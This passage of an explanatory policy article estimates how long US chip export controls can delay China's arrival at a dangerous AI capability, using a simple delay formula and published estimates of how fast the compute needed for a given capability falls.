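# How long chip controls can delay a dangerous AI capability, and what the delay is worth

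## What does it mean to buy time with chip controls?

Chip controls are legal limits on selling or renting out the processors that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or on selling the equipment that makes those processors. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022, and has negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their equipment rules with its own. The more careful defenders of the controls expect them to delay China in reaching a given AI capability, not to stop it permanently, and they call this buying time. The phrase leaves open which capability is delayed and what date the delay is measured from.

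### What the chips do

AI chips carry out far more calculations at the same time than ordinary processors do. Developers need them for both training and inference. Training produces a model by using the chips to process a large body of text, images or other data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model, which happens each time a user asks a question or a program gives the model a task. Researchers call the computing power used for either stage "compute" and count it in operations (FLOP) or in chips.

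GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, relied on roughly 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip, according to Barath Harithas's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Only a few companies can manufacture such chips, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) points out, and the chips need specialised memory that is also scarce. Because there are so few manufacturers, governments can hope to control the supply.

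Heim and Huang, two AI policy researchers, estimated in January 2025 that AI companies typically use 60–80% of their compute to run models for users. The same chips also generate artificial training data for the next model. With fewer chips, a country's labs can therefore run fewer experiments, serve fewer customers and produce less data. The effect on dangerous uses depends on how much compute they need. Heim and Huang note that a lack of chips could be a serious barrier to mass surveillance, which requires large-scale deployment, but that controls do less to prevent an application with a single user, which needs little compute.

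### What the controls restrict

The simplest target for controls is the finished chip. An exporter needs a licence to ship a processor above a certain performance level to China, and the government can refuse to grant one.

But a company can use chips without owning them, by renting time in a data centre in another country and sending its work there over the internet. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) listed such rentals among the ways around the US rules, which did not forbid them at the time. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

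The remaining target is chipmaking equipment. If China could buy the right machines, especially the lithography tools that print circuits onto silicon with ultraviolet light, it could make its own advanced chips and ignore the other restrictions. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the US first cut off China's access to chips, then to the software and machinery for designing and making them, and finally to the components China would need to build such machinery itself.

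The US rules have changed almost every year, so anyone estimating how much time chip controls buy has to specify which version of the rules they assume. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the changes up to September 2025. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, restricted some chipmaking equipment and the A100 and H100, the leading chips of the American designer Nvidia. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower connections between chips kept them just below the limits. The Bureau restricted those chips too in 2023, and Nvidia brought out the H20. In 2024 the Bureau also restricted high-bandwidth memory. The second Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. It first required a licence for the H20 and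 then approved its sale, and in January 2026 it opened the stronger H200 to case-by-case licensing.

### Staying ahead of a rival, or keeping it below a line

People who support chip controls can want two different things from them. One is a lead, in which case the controls succeed if American AI stays better than Chinese AI, however good Chinese AI becomes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that made it possible to export the H200 to China, has this aim. Its conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States, and it limits shipments of each product to China to half of what American customers have received. Harithas, who does not expect a perfect embargo, also has a lead in mind when he writes that the goal is to raise what it takes to compete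 at the frontier until improvised supplies of chips no longer suffice.

The other aim, a fixed-capability goal, is to keep a rival from reaching a specified level of ability, however far the frontier has moved in the meantime. The level might be the point at which a model can break into well-defended computer networks without help, or can guide someone with little training through the design of a biological weapon. A model that can do this remains dangerous even if better models exist elsewhere.

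Hampton draws the same distinction between relative and absolute capabilities, and argues that better algorithms leave a gap in the controls if the absolute level is what matters. His stand-in for a dangerous level is the amount of training compute above which a US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their work. He judged that Chinese labs might reach the equivalent of that level within a few years through algorithmic improvements alone.

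Staying ahead of China and delaying its development of a dangerous capability can call for opposite decisions. The US can still stay ahead if it sells China H200s in numbers capped at half of American purchases. But the sales also give Chinese labs more compute, so they reach any given capability sooner. An official who defends the sales by pointing to the American lead therefore hasn't addressed the concern that China will develop a particular weapon sooner.

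### Why a fixed line does not hold

A lead can in principle last as long as the leader keeps moving. A fixed line cannot, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model. It has two steps. Hardware turns money into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance, by which they mean a direct measure such as a model's error rate on test data. If i is the money a developer invests in training compute, fₕ the price performance of hardware and fₐ the efficiency of algorithms, then performance p is

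p = fₐ(fₕ(i)).

Both functions improve with time, because engineers build chips that do more operations per dollar and researchers find ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. As a result, reaching a given performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. On a graph of performance against investment, the curve moves left and up.

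Their example is a program that sorts photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with 93% accuracy. Training one cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, roughly a 200-fold fall. Over that period, the price performance of AI hardware doubled about every two years, a factor of four, and the compute needed for this accuracy halved every nine months, a factor of about 40. Together, these trends give a factor of about 160, which roughly accounts for the fall. Most of it came from better algorithms, which export rules on chips do not restrict.

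Pilz and colleagues show how this affects the spread of an ability by following an unspecified "Capability X" through three types of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to push the frontier. Secondary actors, such as a company that builds AI into its products, spend seriously but do not try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small groups. At the start, nobody can train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investors reach it first and are the only ones to have it for a while. Further improvement brings it within the budget of secondary actors, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then, the large investors have models far beyond X. Pilz and colleagues predict this order but give no dates, because their curves are illustrations and they make no claim about the slopes.

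A state under chip controls can have as much money as a large compute investor but only as many chips as a secondary actor. In the formula, controls worsen fₕ for that state, because its labs get fewer operations per dollar or hit a limit on operations that more money can't raise. The other function, fₐ, keeps improving. Even if controls froze a Chinese lab's compute at its present level, better algorithms would get more out of the same chips each year, and the lab would eventually cross whatever threshold Washington had set. Real controls don't freeze compute, and Chinese firms continue to add chips. Harithas, using projections, expected China to have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million in the United States.

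The argument depends on algorithms continuing to improve and on those improvements reaching the denied state. Pilz and colleagues start with a basic model in which everyone benefits equally from new methods, each actor's spending stays constant, and actors can use only models they have trained themselves. They then relax each assumption. Leading labs have become secretive, which makes followers wait longer. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Leaders have also raised their spending much faster than others, which widens their advantage. But a developer can publish a model's parameters, or a spy can steal them, and the recipient then has Capability X without training anything. This last possibility is the most damaging for a fixed-capability goal because it can end the wait in a day.

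Whether a dangerous capability causes a disaster once it spreads depends on what the leaders can do with their more advanced models. In computer security, a stronger model might find and repair flaws before a weaker one exploits them, so a lead would still help after the capability has spread. Defence looks harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still cannot easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Where attack is easier than defence, the useful time is what they call the critical period, between the discovery of a dangerous capability and the point when malicious or irresponsible actors get it. They want governments to use this period to build defences. They also consider restricting the spread of the worst capabilities through worldwide coordination and strict oversight of compute, but concede that even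 this may not achieve full control. Heim and Huang similarly argue that capabilities will spread despite export controls, and that other policies have to use the time the controls buy.

### Delay and lag

"Time bought" can mean either delay or lag. Delay is how much later an actor reaches a capability with chip controls than it would have without them. Lag is the observed time by which one actor's models trail another's, whatever the cause, so only delay measures what the controls achieved.

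Suppose an American lab reaches some capability in January 2027 and a Chinese lab reaches it in January 2028, a lag of twelve months. Suppose also that with free access to chips the Chinese lab would have reached it in September 2027. Then the controls caused a delay of four months. The other eight months of the lag would have existed anyway, because the Chinese lab started later, had less experienced staff and had to work out for itself methods that the Americans kept secret.

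Chinese labs lagged well behind OpenAI even before country-wide controls on AI chips began in October 2022. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, studied 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022. The first on their list to match GPT-3's training compute was Yuan 1.0, which used about 12% more. The Chinese server maker Inspur released it in October 2021, seventeen months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Equal compute does not guarantee equal ability, so this gap is only a rough measure of how far behind Chinese labs were, but the October 2022 rules cannot have caused it. Ding and Xiao also found that Chinese developers were short of compute in this period. Alibaba, for example, had planned to train its PLUG model for 120 days but cut the run to 35. Even a visible shortage of chips is therefore weak evidence that export controls are responsible for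 it.

The opposite mistake is to take a small lag as proof that controls have failed. Many commentators drew that conclusion when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, with results close to those of leading American systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek had acquired most of its training chips while selling them to China was still legal. New export rules do not remove chips already in place, and Heim and Huang expected the effect to show only when Chinese data centres needed to upgrade or expand.

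The lag can also change when nothing changes in the denied state. If American labs double their spending and reach a capability six months sooner, the lag grows by six months, but China still reaches that capability on the same date, so the delay is unchanged. A slowdown at American labs would likewise shrink the lag without changing the delay. The delay can even be longer than the lag, if the denied state would have reached the capability first without the controls.

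Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Attributing this whole lag to chip controls assumes that Chinese labs would otherwise have been level with American ones, and the record from before October 2022 gives little reason to think so.

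## How is the length of the delay calculated?

Nobody can observe when a Chinese lab would have reached a capability with free access to chips, so any figure for the delay has to come from a calculation. The simplest one uses three numbers: how fast the compute required for the capability falls, how fast the targeted country's compute grows, and how much the controls reduce that country's compute.

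### From a shortage of chips to a number of months

Suppose that a lab acquires the capability once it can carry out one sufficiently large training run. Let N be the number of operations this run would take today. Better algorithms and data divide the requirement by g each year, where g is the catch-up rate, so after t years the run takes N/gᵗ operations. Let C be the largest run that the denied state could carry out today without controls. If its compute grows by a factor of h each year, its largest run after t years is C × hᵗ. The state reaches the capability when its compute equals the requirement:

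C × hᵗ = N / gᵗ

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives the arrival date without controls:

t = ln(N/C) / (ln g + ln h)

Controls leave the state with R times less compute, where R is the denial factor. Putting C/R in place of C adds ln R to the top of the fraction. The delay is the difference between the two arrival dates:

delay = ln R / (ln g + ln h)

N and C no longer appear in the formula, so an analyst can calculate the delay without knowing how much compute the capability requires. The state's position improves by a factor of g × h each year, and the delay is the time it needs to make up a shortfall of R.

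Suppose controls cut the state's compute to a tenth (R = 10), but that compute still doubles each year (h = 2). If g is 3, the state's position improves sixfold a year, and the delay is about 15 months. The delay falls to 11 months at g = 6, 8 months at g = 16 and 6 months at g = 60. Published estimates of g differ this much. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a median of 16 under one reading of its data, and gives an 80% range of 2 to 200 for the coming year.

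The choice of h = 2 is fairly cautious. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, and the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If a denied state somehow matched the frontier's fivefold growth, it would make up a tenfold shortfall in 10 months at g = 3.

| Catch-up rate (g) | R = 10, h = 2 | R = 5, h = 2 | R = 10, h = 1 |
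|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 months | 11 months | 25 months |
| 6 | 11 months | 8 months | 15 months |
| 16 | 8 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 60 | 6 months | 4 months | 7 months |

The last column shows a frozen chip stock, where better algorithms alone have to make up the shortfall. The formula uses the same h with and without controls, but a state with a frozen stock would presumably have added chips if it could. The 25 months therefore apply only to a capability that the state would otherwise be reaching today. For later capabilities, the delay is longer because the freeze also prevents the growth the state's chip stock would have had in the meantime.

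Because the delay depends on the logarithm of R, raising R brings diminishing returns. At g = 3 and h = 2, each doubling of R adds 4.6 months, whether from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. Doubling the 15-month delay would require R = 100, which means denying the state 99% of the compute instead of 90%.

Tight controls are also more vulnerable to smuggling. At R = 10, the denied state has 10% of the compute it would have had without controls. Smuggled chips equal to another 10% would halve R to 5 and shorten the delay by 4.6 months, from about 15 months to about 11. At R = 100, smuggled chips equal to just 1% of the uncontrolled total would also halve R and shorten the delay by 4.6 months. At R = 10, that quantity would shorten it by less than one month.

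### Controls that slow growth

New export rules work by lowering h. They leave installed chips in place, so R is close to 1 on the day the rules take effect and rises only as the denied state goes without chips it would otherwise have bought.

Here the distance to the capability matters. Suppose it needs 100 times the compute the state has today and g is 3. With compute tripling each year (h = 3), the state reaches the capability in ln 100 / (ln 3 + ln 3), or 2.1 years. If controls cut h to 1.5, it takes 3.1 years, a delay of just under a year. By then the state has about an eighth of the compute it would otherwise have had, and the delay formula gives the same result with R at about 8 and h = 3. At g = 16, the same cut delays the capability by only about three months, because algorithms close most of the gap and the state needs few extra chips.

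Growth controls cause a longer delay the earlier they start. In the example with g = 3, the delay is almost 12 months if controls begin today, six months if they begin a year from now, and about three months if they begin 18 months from now. A government that waits until an American lab demonstrates a dangerous capability therefore gives up most of the benefit. If the Chinese labs are seven months behind at that point, which has been their average lag since 2023, halving h from 3 to 1.5 delays them by about three months.

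An immediate cut in compute, by contrast, causes the same delay whenever it happens, as long as the state has not yet reached the capability. Ending a Chinese company's existing rentals in foreign data centres is closer to an immediate cut than banning future chip sales is.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found the same pattern when they modeled a possible slowdown in OpenAI's spending. They measured progress by the length of the software tasks that models complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a task takes a human. On OpenAI's spending projections, models that complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, which comes later, the delay is seven years. These delays are so long partly because Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends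 on compute, whereas the delay formula holds g constant.

Scharre (2024) made an early calculation for export controls in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He imagined an actor permanently limited to chips from 2020, the year Nvidia released the A100. Because computing power per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, this actor would fall further behind in what it could buy for the same money. A frontier model that cost about $280 million to train in 2024 would cost this actor about $1 billion, and by 2027 it would have to pay roughly ten times as much as an actor with the latest chips.

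Scharre also assumed that the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every 8.4 months (g = 2.7). He concluded that the restricted actor could match frontier models two to three years after they appeared. With R = 10, g = 2.7 and h = 1, the delay formula gives 28 months, which is within that range. His figure is a lag, but it can be treated as a delay because his restricted actor differs from the frontier only in its hardware. He assumed perfect enforcement and ignored the engineering difficulty of training on ever larger numbers of old chips. The limit on chip quality has also not stayed fixed, since the United States has opened the much stronger H200 to licensing.

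### How well the assumptions hold

The formula treats a capability as something a model either has or lacks, but Pilz and colleagues point out that most thresholds are gradual. Language models, for example, went from incoherent to coherent text quickly, but without a jump. If a model's success rate at some task climbs from 10% to 90% as compute rises tenfold, controls postpone every success rate in that range by the same number of months, so the length of the delay doesn't depend on which one counts as the threshold. But at g = 3 and h = 2, the denied state takes 15 months to go from 10% to 90%, so two officials who agree on every number in the formula can still disagree by more than a year about when the danger begins.

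The assumption of a single training run is harder to defend. R should compare the largest runs the state could carry out with and without controls, and national chip totals are a poor guide to their size. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. A follower that learns from the leader what works can skip much of this exploration. In principle, a state with a tenth of OpenAI's research compute could have matched those final runs by using all of it on them, and its effective R would have been close to 1.

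A denied lab can also use fewer chips for longer, but this gains it little time. Suppose it stretches a three-month run to nine months. The run now contains three times as many operations, so at g = 3 and h = 2 the lab can start about seven months earlier. But the run takes six months longer, so the lab finishes little more than a month sooner.

Epoch AI derived the rule that the best length for a training run, in years, is one divided by the growth rate of compute (the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor). A lab that starts later gets more and better chips, and beyond this length, that advantage outweighs the benefit of more training time. At the frontier's recent growth rate, the best length is about nine months, which Epoch AI expects leading developers to reach around 2027. For a state whose compute only doubles each year, the best length is 17 months. Including the threefold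 yearly improvement in algorithms shortens this to under seven months.

The calculation covers only training. Hampton notes that many efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for training by using more compute at inference. A lab that relies on these gains may build a dangerous model on schedule but still lack the chips to run it for many users.

The compute requirement, N, drops out of the formula for an immediate cut, but the delay from growth controls depends heavily on it. At g = 3, cutting h from 3 to 1.5 delays the capability by 6 months if it needs 10 times today's compute, 12 months if it needs 100 times, and 17 months if it needs 1,000 times. Nobody knows the requirement until a lab has built a model with the capability.

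The formula also assumes that only a lack of chips holds the lab back. Pilz and colleagues stress that large training runs need scarce engineering talent, and that good data can run short. Suppose a Chinese lab would have enough compute in 12 months without controls and in 27 months with them, but needs 20 months to assemble the data and expertise. The controls then delay it by 7 months rather than 15. If the data and expertise take 30 months, the controls do not delay it at all.

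Finally, the formula takes g as given, although controls might lower it by starving researchers of compute for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that US export controls are unlikely to have much effect of this kind. The denied state may also depend on the leader for new methods. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this dependence explicitly. A follower advances each month by its own research, a, and by a fraction δ of the gap between itself and the leader, as the leader's methods reach it. If the leader halts when the gap is G, the follower draws level after

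T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. Since the leader has stopped, its level is a fixed line, and any addition to T is a delay.

In a fuller version of the model, with accelerating progress and illustrative numbers, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's methods. It needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which represents hardware restrictions, adds 1.3 months. Cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the rate at which the leader's methods spread adds 2.9. The hardware figures are small partly because growth controls have little time to take effect when the follower is only a year from catching up. But if a denied state gets most of its progress from abroad, better secrecy at American labs could delay it more than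 further chip controls would.

### When developers with small budgets catch up

A developer whose spending never rises is an extreme case of slow compute growth. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that models from such "meek" developers will still come close to the best, because each further multiplication of compute improves performance by less. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at MIT, shows that this depends on how performance is measured.

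They work with effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. A small developer's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year, thanks to cheaper hardware and better algorithms. A frontier developer gets the same improvements and also spends more each year, so its effective compute grows by a larger factor, b. Both start from C₀. Fogelson and colleagues call a performance measure P "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually vanishes, that is, if

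P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0

as t grows, for any b > a > 1. Otherwise the measure is "mighty". They prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek, since both developers end up near the limit. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, given a mild condition on its shape. Few useful measures grow that slowly.

For the same skill, a more expensive model's advantage can fade or last, depending on how the skill is used. If a software engineer checks a coding program's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, the advantage fades because success cannot exceed 100%. If the engineer wants the program to work alone for as long as possible, the advantage lasts because tasks have no maximum length. In chess, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so extra compute no longer helps against people, although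 the strongest programs may go on improving against each other.

Fogelson and colleagues also estimate how fast the small developer moves. They assume that each year hardware improves by a factor of 1.36, algorithms improve by a factor of 2.8 and frontier spending grows by a factor of 3.0. The small developer then advances at ln(1.36 × 2.8) / ln(1.36 × 2.8 × 3.0), or about 0.55 times the frontier's pace. If both start from the same point, the small developer's lag grows over time. It reaches the frontier's level at one year about ten months later, and the frontier's level at five years about four years later.

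A denied state's position is somewhat different, because it can spend more but may not get the better hardware. With the same figures for algorithms and the frontier, a state whose compute doubles each year would move at 0.71 times the frontier's pace, so it would need seven years to make the progress the frontier makes in five. If its chip stock were frozen, it would move at 0.42 times the frontier's pace and need almost twelve years.

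Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls act as "a delay rather than a permanent ceiling" where performance has a limit, so long as the restricted state's effective compute keeps growing exponentially. Where performance has no limit, controls can preserve a lasting gap, but the slower developer still reaches any fixed level, such as completing a one-month hacking task unaided. Whether performance has a limit matters more for what happens after that level is reached. Some harms, such as guiding a novice through key steps in making a weapon, grow little once a model crosses a threshold. Others keep growing as models improve, because an attacker can hit more targets or attack faster.

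The theorems describe the long run and don't predict when small developers will catch up. On a meek measure, the gap between frontier and small developers normally widens before it closes, so a frontier developer can increase its lead for years on a capability that will eventually be common. Secrecy at the leading labs would slow small developers down, but Fogelson and colleagues still expect them to catch up on meek measures as long as some progress is shared.

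## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Published estimates of the catch-up rate range from about 3 to about 60 times a year. Some of this spread is uncertainty, since most AI companies keep their training compute secret and outsiders have to guess it. The studies also differ in what they estimate. Some estimate how soon a follower can match an existing capability with less compute than the leader used, while others estimate how fast the frontier would advance if developers' compute stayed the same and only their methods improved. The delay from chip controls depends mainly on the follower's speed, because a state denied chips usually reaches a capability after someone else has shown that it is possible.

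### Better text prediction

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who compared how well hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), an attempt to explain the gain, puts it at a factor of 22,000 over the whole period. It also cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that this total may be about ten times too high, because better algorithms and more compute tended to arrive together. That would lower the yearly factor to about 2.

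An estimate of g based on pretraining alone leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Measures of text prediction do not capture this stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

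### Many benchmarks on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured what models can do after all their training, using benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. Benchmark results are hard to compare over time because models soon get nearly everything right on a test and researchers replace it with a harder one. But many models have been tested on several benchmarks, and these overlaps let researchers compare two models that have never been given the same test.

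Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores climb as capability rises. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a much weaker one scores close to zero, and a much stronger one gets almost everything right. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 known scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The zero point is arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy test. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version with larger numbers, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

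A single capability score doesn't show where a model is specialised. Claude models, for example, do better on a coding benchmark than their score predicts and worse on one that uses images. But the ECI does capture gains that measures of pretraining miss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models (whose parameters anyone can download) while holding the quality of their text prediction constant. Their ECI scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models.

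To separate better algorithms from more compute, Ho and colleagues write capability as

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of additional compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimate k from models that one developer trained with the same methods in different sizes, since only compute should differ between them. Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families give an average k of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Among frontier models, b rises by 0.297 a year. A year of better algorithms is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

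This figure depends heavily on k, which Ho and colleagues derive from only twelve models, all from one company. If extra compute helps less than they think, better algorithms must have contributed more. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Including statistical error, they put the range at 1 to 50. Estimating k from all models with known compute gives 2.7 to 3.5, but this probably understates progress, because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so k includes some of the gain from algorithms. A regression on compute and release date gives 20.

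Ho and colleagues also calculated the rate for the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, and got 9. A follower with few chips has more reason to imitate these efficient models than the largest ones.

### Following the cheapest model

The December 2025 analysis from MIRI's technical governance team does not require an estimate of k. Its author combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, in steps of five points, the author selected every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of these models' compute over time gives the yearly fall.

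Twelve capability levels had enough models to fit a trend line, and the compute needed to reach them fell by between 2-fold and 30,000-fold a year. The median was 16-fold. A weighted geometric mean, with weights the author chose by judgement, gave 57-fold, which the post's title rounds to 60. As a check, the author compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on benchmarks. At that pace, compute requirements would fall about 40-fold in a year.

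The author's central forecast was that the compute needed would fall 20-fold over the following year. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The author predicted that a year later, the least compute needed to train a model with about the same score would be around 1.9 × 10²³ operations.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected in the comments that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers were widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. That is weak evidence of how fast anyone can catch up with GPT or Claude. The author reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. Shah accepted that the two models were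 not the main cause, but still thought the change was large for so few data points.

Shah was more concerned about the spread of the results. In one version of the analysis, the yearly fall ranged from 1.2-fold to 19,000-fold, which suggested that the method was unreliable. The author agreed that no single number deserved much confidence, but said even the low end was generally above the old figure of 3.

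Ho and colleagues had already tried almost the same method in an appendix and got falls of 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of 10-fold. They considered it less reliable than their main method. It can go wrong, as in their example of GPT-5, which appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 5¹²-fold in a year, or more than 200 million-fold.

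The oldest models in MIRI's data cause a similar distortion. GPT-4 scores 21.5 and is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. Weaker models trained with less compute had probably passed the lowest levels earlier, but they lack either a score or a compute estimate. The lines for those levels therefore start too high and fall too steeply.

Shah also objected that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data, which would make newer models look more capable than they are. The author accepted this as an important limitation. Ho and colleagues tested for this effect by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks whose results they don't. Models scored 0.12 higher on the published ones, but the difference was not statistically significant and equals less than three months of frontier progress. Tuning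 probably exaggerates g, but not enough to raise it from 3 to 16.

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, so they get better results from the same training but need more compute for every answer. Shah argued that training compute has therefore stopped being a good measure of cost. The author thought this mattered little for catastrophic misuse, because a single dangerous task is cheap to run. In one experiment, language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. This argument holds for a small group with one target, but not for a state that wants to run thousands of copies.

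The switch to reasoning may also have been a one-time gain. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that it was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Spread over two years, a tenfold gain multiplies the yearly rate by 3.2. Without it, MIRI's median of 16 would be about 5, close to the 6 in the Rosetta Stone paper. This correction is rough because MIRI's lines cover different periods, but it is a reason to expect slower catch-up unless another change of similar size comes along.

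Despite these disagreements, the two sides made similar forecasts. Shah thought 3 was too low and predicted that, after a year, the model matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with the least compute would need about 3 × 10²³ operations, a 13-fold fall. He added that this measure would probably overstate true catch-up progress.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to specific improvements. They trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the period. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half the compute. Together they made the models 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network most language models used before transformers began replacing it in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. With published estimates for other advances, such as better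 training data, the total gain came to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the efficiency gain by training LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. To reach an easy level of text prediction, a transformer needed about an eighth of the compute an LSTM did. At a harder level, which takes larger models, it needed only a twenty-ninth. If this trend continued up to the training runs of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers would by itself reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data, which developers adopted after 2022, gives a further factor of 3.7 at that scale. All the gains together come to a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 a year. But the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 extend the trend far beyond the sizes tested.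 The work also leaves out reinforcement learning.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A new design might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. An outsider who tests it on small models would think it barely worth adopting.

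This makes g less like a steady rate for a fixed capability. The transformer sharply reduced the compute needed for any capability that had required a large LSTM, but only once. As developers trained larger models, its advantage over LSTMs kept growing, and a study that uses LSTMs as the baseline counts this growth as further progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that a series of ever larger modern transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but does not improve at all when measured against a slightly simpler transformer. MIRI's method avoids this problem because it compares the compute that developers used in actual training runs.

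Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with more compute have gained more from better algorithms. At 10¹⁶ operations, they estimate only a 20-fold gain over ten years, less than the improvement in hardware. This difference between developers matters more for a lead than for a delay. If future innovations behave as the transformer did, a lab with a tenth of the frontier's compute will get a little under half the frontier's gain from them, and will fall further behind. But under the new method, a given capability requires the same compute at every lab, so the denied state's shortage does not grow. The compute requirement should fall more for capabilities that need big training runs, which probably include dangerous capabilities at the frontier.

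### Methods that one company keeps to itself

A state denied chips benefits from falling compute requirements only if its labs know the methods that lower them. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate shared from private knowledge. They used training compute, release period and developer to explain the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attributed the unexplained part of each score to the individual model.

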